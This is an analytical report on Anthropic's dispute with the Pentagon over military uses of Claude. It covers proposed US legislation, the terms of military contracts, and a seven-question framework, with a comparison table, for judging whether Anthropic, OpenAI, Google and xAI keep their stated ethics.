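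The Pentagon could answer that a human still makes the judgement, but earlier. An officer who sends a drone to destroy tanks in an empty desert for one hour has considered who is likely to be there and whether the attack is worth it. The disagreement is about whether a judgement covering an area and a period can replace one about each attack. It plausibly can in the desert, but this is much more doubtful in a town, where a school bus may arrive after the officer has launched the drone.

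The scholars' standard is also stricter than Anthropic's for weapons under human control. An officer who hurriedly approves an attack satisfies Anthropic's limit but has hardly weighed whether the attack is proportionate. If the scholars are right, some of the targeting that Anthropic permits is wrong too.

Four human rights and technology groups made that criticism directly in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), filed in California in support of neither side. They had made a similar argument in March, when one of their lawyers said Anthropic's "meager restrictions" must not set the standard, according to the Abolitionist Law Center (2026). She said the limits allowed mass civilian deaths and the mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. The groups also alleged that Claude was already helping the Pentagon commit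 war crimes in Iran. Judge Lin did not rule on that allegation.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued in a brief that developers have a duty to set limits because the law has gaps (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They wrote that no comprehensive federal law governs the domestic use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, and that until one does, developers' limits are "a vital safeguard" against catastrophic misuse. They added that no enforceable legal standard governs when an autonomous weapon may attack. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the law of war applies to every weapon, but they were right that no statute specifically deals with either use.

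Knowing a model's failures does not give a company the authority to decide which risks are worth taking, which weakens the developer's case. Anthropic may know better than anyone how often Claude misreads an image, but a commander might still reasonably accept a system that misidentifies one object in ten if human analysts misidentify one in six. Because the company knows about the errors, it has a strong duty to tell the commander about them and a good reason not to vouch for the system. It has even less special authority over surveillance, because how much privacy Americans should have is a political question.

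A company can still refuse to take part in something it believes is wrong, even if it is not an expert. That is a good reason for Anthropic to turn down a contract, but it does not show that Anthropic's judgement should bind the military. The blog post *Legal Brief by OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the employees' brief but wrongly attributes it to OpenAI. It draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap in the law, arguing for passing laws instead of letting developers "arbitrarily impose their own views".

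### Legislation on the two uses

The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley had argued for legislation before the dispute began. They studied the terms that AI developers attach to their models and found compelling reasons for courts not to enforce many of them, including that they discourage honest research and limit competition. Henderson and Lemley (2025) wanted "statutory provisions, not private fiat" to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Their doubts about enforcement apply less to a contract that a company negotiates with the government. But a statute has a large advantage over any contract, because it binds the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model.

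Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on military AI and that this was Congress's fault, Newswav reported. In March she introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban three uses of AI by the Pentagon, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Two correspond to Anthropic's limits, and the third is launching nuclear weapons.

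Her bill may restrict weapons less than it sounds. According to Responsible Statecraft, it would stop autonomous weapons from killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", which is nearly the wording of the Pentagon's own directive. The bill would probably allow the same weapons as the directive. Its main benefit would be that Hegseth could no longer change the standard by rewriting a department policy.

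On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democrat, proposed a bill closer to Anthropic's position. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would ban mass domestic surveillance with AI and the development of "offensive fully autonomous weapons". The word "offensive" leaves room for missile defence, but it relies on a distinction between offensive and defensive weapons that Michael had told Amodei does not exist. No other lawmaker had joined the bill when Defense One covered it in *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

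Another bill, described by MeriTalk, would restrict acquiring personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections". That might not cover the practice Anthropic was most worried about, since agencies maintain that they can legally buy location data. The bill's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful, because if a few people with a model can do the work of thousands of analysts, it matters more that those few can safely report abuse.

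The Pentagon told reporters that it already complied with such limits. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Newswav reported. If so, a law setting those limits would barely change what it does. But no law defines mass surveillance, so the Pentagon and Anthropic could both sincerely oppose it and still disagree about whether it includes profiling Americans from purchased data. A useful bill would have to specify this.

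Some of these proposals have made progress through the yearly defence bill, which is not yet law. In March, Senator Adam Schiff was considering the bill as a route for his own draft, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Slotkin said in June that she expected the Senate's base text to include her limits, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*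 (2026).

The main argument against leaving the limits to Congress is that it is slow. The 2024 bill on purchased data stalled in the Senate while language models improved greatly. A statute would also be hard to enforce on classified networks, where outsiders rarely learn of violations. The Institute for Law & AI suggests requiring a form of "advice and consent" for major government uses of AI, a term taken from the Senate's power over treaties and senior appointments. Approval before deployment would at least not depend on someone discovering abuse afterwards.

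A law on the two uses would also leave companies free to refuse to supply AI for them. If Congress allowed lethal autonomous weapons after a public debate, Anthropic could still decline to supply Claude for them, but it would have a much harder time arguing that its own limits were needed because the law had not caught up.

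## How outsiders judge whether contracts fit a company's stated ethics

Until Congress passes a law on military uses of AI, most limits on them are in company policies and in contracts that few outsiders can read. Investors, customers, rights groups and staff who want to know whether a company keeps its word have to compare its conduct with its promises, and it is hard to fault a company this way if it has promised very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, as saying that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". Mistral earns 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue from defence, but given that position it is hard to call the company hypocritical. Checking whether a company is consistent therefore doesn't settle whether its military work is right.

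### Seven questions

To compare a company's military contracts with its stated ethics, an assessor has to answer seven questions:

1. What does the company's public policy prohibit?
2. Do government customers get a different policy?
3. What are the terms of the contract, and who can read them?
4. How does the contract define its key words?
5. Who can grant exceptions or change the rules?
6. Can the company detect a breach, or stop one?
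7. What did the company do when a customer tested its limits?

A company's published prohibitions may not show what it allows government customers to do. The public policy on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 bans using Claude for battlefield management and for software that operates weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". But the policy still contains an exception for government customers that dates from 2024. Anthropic decides what to allow them, and the clause does not require it to announce the decision. An assessor who read only the bans would wrongly conclude that Claude could never have been part of the Maven Smart System.

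Definitions matter just as much. Anthropic tells ordinary customers in some detail what human review means. Before a landlord acts on Claude's ranking of rental applications, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must "meaningfully review" it. The landlord must also tell applicants that AI was involved. Neither Anthropic nor the courts have published a similar requirement for an officer who approves a target. The Pentagon's version of the policy may have included one, but outsiders cannot check.

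Trope explains that contracts under the ordinary defence purchasing rules contain a disputes clause, which obliges the supplier to keep working until the dispute is over. A company that thought the military was breaking its limits on use might therefore have to keep supplying the model for months. If it stopped anyway, the Pentagon could record this in the performance reports that agencies consult before awarding new work. Prototype agreements like those of 2025 may leave the company freer to stop, so an assessor needs to know which type of agreement the company signed.

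A company's conduct under pressure is usually the best evidence, because a promise is easy to keep until a customer objects to it. Google's conduct in early 2026 is mixed evidence. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In April it signed the classified agreement, which reportedly gives it no veto over lawful uses. The review process could evidently end Google's involvement in a particular weapons project. It is much less useful once Google supplies a general model, because the military then chooses the projects and Google may never hear of them.

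### What the evidence can show

Old copies of a policy are the best evidence of what a company promised on a given date. The Intercept used old copies of OpenAI's policy to show that the company deleted the words "military and warfare" in 2024. An archived Anthropic policy shows that the company's exception for government customers is older than its dispute with the Pentagon. But these copies don't show whether anyone enforced the policies.

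*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the usage rules of five model families in a table and lists military use as a separate restriction only for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Yet in February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. The table also shows how summaries lose detail, since Meta's rules for Llama bar military use too, with exceptions for the United States and its allies.

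The Intercept (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of procurement records on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The records include later amendments and confirm that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", but the government had blacked out large parts of many documents.

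Other records are harder to get. Trope notes that the government does not release contractor performance reports under that act, and that Google's original Maven contract is still not public. A search for a company's own contracts can also miss much of its military business. Claude reached many military users through Palantir, so the relevant terms may be in an agreement between two private companies.

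Outsiders know far more about Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon than about any rival's because of its lawsuits, in which executives and officials made sworn statements that the other side could challenge. No comparable lawsuit has made public details of the contracts of OpenAI, Google or xAI. Even so, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called a fact undisputed, it meant only that nobody had contested it. The court cited declarations by Anthropic's own staff for many of its findings on how Claude Gov works. The government had a strong motive to dispute those declarations, so its failure to do so is fairly good evidence that they are accurate.

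Journalists are almost the only public source on how the military used a model in a particular operation. They mostly depend on anonymous officials, who may not know which part of a system was the language model. People who repeat a story also tend to drop its caveats. In its evidence on Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute wrote that press reports "suggested" Claude "may have been involved" in targeting the school in Minab. In its key findings, the institute called this "a reported link" to the strike, although Claude's part in it remains unproven.

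A company's public statement is useful because others can hold the company to it, but it is weaker evidence about things the company cannot see or has reason to present favourably. OpenAI said it thought its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, "including Anthropic's". OpenAI had probably not read Anthropic's contract, and elsewhere on the same page it qualified the comparison with "based on what we know".

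Google's spokesperson said the company applies its expertise to areas like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). But the contract reportedly permits any lawful government purpose, so an assessor can learn very little about its limits from these harmless examples, even if they are all real.

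Employees can explain how a company wrote its rules. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* draws on Shoker's experience as head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, a job she held for about three years and left in June 2025. Colleagues often asked her for feedback on military policies. She argues that most commentary on the Anthropic dispute missed how little the public knows about AI companies' contracts with defence and intelligence agencies, and she describes "significant confusion" over military uses. But few employees have security clearances, so even a well-placed critic may know the policy without knowing what the military does with the model.

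Investors could in principle demand more information, but they often know little themselves. *Anthropic and Washington*, by Open MIC, a group that organises shareholders of technology companies, draws on an analysis of 32 privately held companies whose generative AI is used by militaries or marketed to them. Private companies do not have to publish the detailed reports required of listed companies. A pension fund that owns a small share of a private company through a venture capital firm is unlikely to see that company's defence contracts.

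### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed public scorecard that covers military work. For its July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. One of the two new indicators, "Military Use of AI", covers how far a company supplies AI for purposes such as targeting, surveillance or battlefield decisions, and "the policy, transparency and safeguards governing those engagements".

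Those are sensible criteria, but the index has no separate grade for military work. The indicator is one of nine in a domain called "Current Harms", which also includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking AI output. Each expert gives a company one grade for the whole domain and decides how much each indicator counts. If all nine counted equally, changing a company's military mark from an A to an F would lower its domain score by about 0.44 points, roughly the difference between a B- and a C+.

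In this domain Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. According to the institute, the experts explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, so the grades are not verdicts on the companies' Pentagon contracts. The experts praised Anthropic's "good hard red lines" on subjects such as domestic surveillance but criticised its "questionable military engagements". They criticised xAI mainly because people had used Grok to make sexualised images, including of minors.

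Anthropic had the best grade in the domain but was also the only company whose military work the experts explicitly criticised. The institute advised it to "establish stronger safeguards for military use of its AI systems" and gave no such advice to OpenAI, Google or xAI (Future of Life Institute). That difference is hard to justify on the merits, because all three had accepted "all lawful uses" by then. It probably arose because there was more evidence about Anthropic. A company that keeps quiet about its contracts gives graders less to criticise, so a good scorecard should count missing information against it.

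The index was also not designed to measure consistency. Its grading scale for this domain covers how often a company's systems fail and how well they resist attack, but does not cover broken promises. The institute surveyed companies to fill gaps in the public evidence, but none of the survey's four parts was about military contracts. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

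Broader benchmarks help even less with this question. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 38 per cent of major technology companies publish ethical AI principles and that none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. Both figures measure general disclosure, so a company that sells a targeting system could still be counted among the 38 per cent.

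### Human rights reviews

Human rights groups judge companies against an outside standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, published in 2011. Under the principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways its products could harm people, acting to prevent or reduce the harm, checking whether that worked, and reporting on it publicly. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should also help to put it right. The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly.

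The argument for judging contracts by international human rights law is that ethics is too flexible. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* calls ethics, democratic values, safety and responsibility "more malleable and contested" guides than that law. A company can quickly redefine "responsible", as Google arguably did in February 2025, but it cannot redefine the right to life.

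The standard also changes what an assessor asks about a strike like the one on Minab. Amodei argued that a human made the final decision and that the use did not violate the red lines. A human rights reviewer would ask what Anthropic did, before supplying a model for targeting software, to find out how it might contribute to civilian deaths. The reviewer would also ask what the company changed after the reports from Iran.

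Amnesty International (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions of this kind on 5 May. OpenAI replied within a week, but Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's response. Anthropic was then suing the government in two cases, which may explain its caution. The lack of a reply does not prove that Anthropic had made no assessment, but it leaves outsiders without evidence of one.

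Contract terms can be part of due diligence. In *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings*, the Global Network Initiative treats them as a possible way to prevent unwanted uses. It expected the litigation over Anthropic's limits to help determine how far companies can rely on them. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling was discouraging because it allowed the Pentagon to exclude a company that had insisted on such terms.

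Other reviewers look at AI companies' investors. *When algorithms go to war*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that investors as well as companies have a responsibility to carry out due diligence. *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, by the Business and Human Rights Centre, found that at least 182 pension funds had invested in companies developing high-risk AI. It also examined whether fund managers check the military work of 32 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it does not rank the developers' contracts.

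None of these groups scores companies on military work. Their approach is also hard to apply on classified networks, because a company cannot check the effects of a model it cannot see in use. A strict reviewer could conclude that no company should supply AI for targeting under those conditions. But if that rule covered all classified work, it would also stop a company from helping the Navy translate repair manuals.

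### Academic studies of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have mostly studied questions related to this one. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with people at AI firms about working for the Pentagon. The interviewees had no common industry standard for ethical AI. Most placed military uses on a spectrum from ordinary commercial applications to lethal effects, and none said that ethical concerns about military use were an absolute "deal breaker" for their firm. The study concluded that such concerns were unlikely to limit the Pentagon's access to commercial technology much.

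A few months later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but this is only a partial counterexample. Anthropic objected to two uses and still wanted to supply the military, so its ethics limited what it would sell without ruling out military sales.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) takes the government's point of view, warning that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what a military can do. From this perspective, Anthropic's limits are a risk for the state to manage, even if the company keeps them faithfully. The paper does not judge whether Anthropic or the government was right.

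*Pathways to AGI* (2026) comes closest to judging consistency. It treats the Pentagon's ultimatum as a test of Anthropic's founding commitments and finds that the company passed. It relies largely on news reports and does not compare the military version of the usage policy with the public one. Like the other studies, it gives no score for military contracts.

### Four companies compared

The table applies the seven questions to the four companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025. "Unknown" marks questions that cannot be answered from public evidence as of early December 2026. Anthropic's column describes its arrangements before the Pentagon removed Claude.

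| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Public policy** | Bans weapons, targeting, battlefield management and tracking people without consent | Red lines on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions | No outright bans on weapons or surveillance since February 2025 | Unknown. The Future of Life Institute lists no military limits |
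| **2. Different terms for government** | Yes, looser, but with the two limits | Yes, all lawful purposes with some limits | Yes, reportedly any lawful government purpose | Reportedly all lawful purposes. Any limits: unknown |
| **3. Contract text** | 2025 award released with heavy redactions. Full military usage policy: unknown | Selected clauses published. The rest: unknown | A few phrases leaked. The rest: unknown | 2025 award released with heavy redactions. Classified agreement: unknown |
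| **4. Definitions** | Unknown for both limits | None in the published clauses. The rest: unknown | None in the leaked phrases. The rest: unknown | Unknown |
| **5. Exceptions and changes** | Anthropic decides on exceptions. Who approves them inside the company: unknown | A new agreement for intelligence agencies, according to OpenAI. Who approves it: unknown | The government can ask for changes to filters. Who approves other changes: unknown | Unknown |
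| **6. Detecting or stopping a breach** | Cannot see use or enforce limits technically | Claims it can do both. Whether it works: unknown | Reportedly no veto. Ability to detect: unknown | Unknown |
| **7. Conduct when tested** | Dropped most restrictions, kept two and lost the Pentagon's business | Accepted all lawful purposes, then added surveillance clauses after criticism | Left the drone swarm challenge, then signed the classified deal | Accepted all lawful purposes. Any objections: unknown |

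Some of the filled cells rest on weak evidence or vague terms. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the full text of Google's contract is classified and the reported phrases come from an anonymous source. eWeek quotes one that covers autonomous weapons "including target selection" without "appropriate human oversight and control". This might cover software that only chooses targets for a person to attack, which OpenAI's published clause does not mention, but its scope depends on the word "appropriate", which is undefined.

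OpenAI's main advantage in the table is the control it says it keeps over its own safeguards. An independent report on how those safeguards work would be much stronger evidence than OpenAI's own description.

OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company all signed the May 2026 agreements, but nobody has published the texts, so outsiders can't tell whether the new agreements replaced the earlier terms or left them in place. Outsiders also don't know whether the two limits apply to the National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

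xAI has the emptiest column. That is no evidence that it has broken a promise, since it has made few in public. The Future of Life Institute found that the company emphasised what its models could do for soldiers "rather than safeguards or limits". An investor who cares about consistency has nothing to complain of there, but an investor who cares about how the military uses Grok has more reason to worry about xAI than about any of the others.

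### Did Anthropic keep its word?

The favourable verdict is based on what Anthropic lost by refusing. *Pathways to AGI* calls the refusal, "from available evidence, the most consequential decision the organisation has made". Hegseth had told Amodei in advance what would happen if Anthropic refused. The company then lost its military business and several large commercial deals. Anthropic also says that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company that treated its principles as advertising would probably have looked for wording it could sign.

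The refusal had commercial benefits too. Claude went to the top of the App Store, and *Pathways to AGI* takes this as a sign that Anthropic's mission and market fit together better than critics had thought. That benefit somewhat weakens the sacrifice as evidence of principle, but Anthropic could not have counted on it on 26 February, when it faced exclusion from the whole federal government.

The study also overstates how much Anthropic refused. It describes the Pentagon as demanding "unrestricted access" to Claude, but the demand was for all lawful uses, and Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic meant the two limits it kept, but poor evidence of its commitment to the rest of its usage policy.

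Critics concentrate on the military uses that Anthropic's two red lines do not prohibit. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* called it "bizarre" that Anthropic was seeking a compromise with the Pentagon while US Central Command was apparently using Claude in a new offensive. The human rights groups represented by Tech Justice Law cited the UN Guiding Principles in their court brief. Under those principles, a company cannot defend a harmful use on the grounds that its red lines did not prohibit it.

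Anthropic replies that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and that democracies need AI to defend themselves. This position is coherent, and the company had stated it publicly before the war in Iran. It explains why Anthropic did not object to targeting in general, but not why the public policy still bans targeting software for everyone else, unless Anthropic thinks an elected government deserves more trust with weapons than a private customer. Anthropic probably does think this, and many people would agree.

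The criticism about surveillance is harder to answer. Suppose an agency buys phone location data from Chicago and Nairobi and wants a model to work out each phone owner's politics, religion and friends. The limit on mass surveillance would forbid this for the Chicago data and permit it for the Nairobi data, although the people in Nairobi lose just as much privacy. Anthropic's public policy forbids tracking "a person" without consent and does not mention nationality, so the company applied a broader rule to its ordinary customers than to the Pentagon.

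Anthropic designed its first exceptions for governments around foreign intelligence work, and American law also protects Americans more than foreigners abroad. Amodei particularly feared that a government would turn AI on its own citizens, which can damage a democracy in a way that spying abroad usually does not. This is a reasonable argument for making domestic surveillance a red line, but it doesn't support having no published limit on mass surveillance of everyone else.

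Other critics want the safeguards built into the model. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* suggests that Claude's constitution should require any use in armed conflict to comply with the law of war, and should have the model flag the precautions that law requires. A model asked to rank a building as a target might then point out that the newest image of the building is seven years old. That could help, but if CNN's sources are right, officials ignored similar warnings from the Pentagon's software before the Minab strike.

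The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic kept its specific promise not to agree to two uses, and suffered serious consequences for it. It had also loosened much broader promises from 2023 and publicly announced only some of the changes. Assessors should conclude that Anthropic stood by its red lines. They should also conclude that its military work does not fit the policy on its website, unless they noticed the clause on government customers.

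Neither Amodei nor his critics can show whether the Pentagon respected the two limits while it used Claude. Some of the evidence may still exist, because the monitoring software on Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt. Officials with clearances, such as staff of the Pentagon's inspector general, could examine the highest-scoring prompts and a random sample of the others. The random sample could catch surveillance requests that look harmless on their own. The officials could then publish the number of breaches without revealing any operation.
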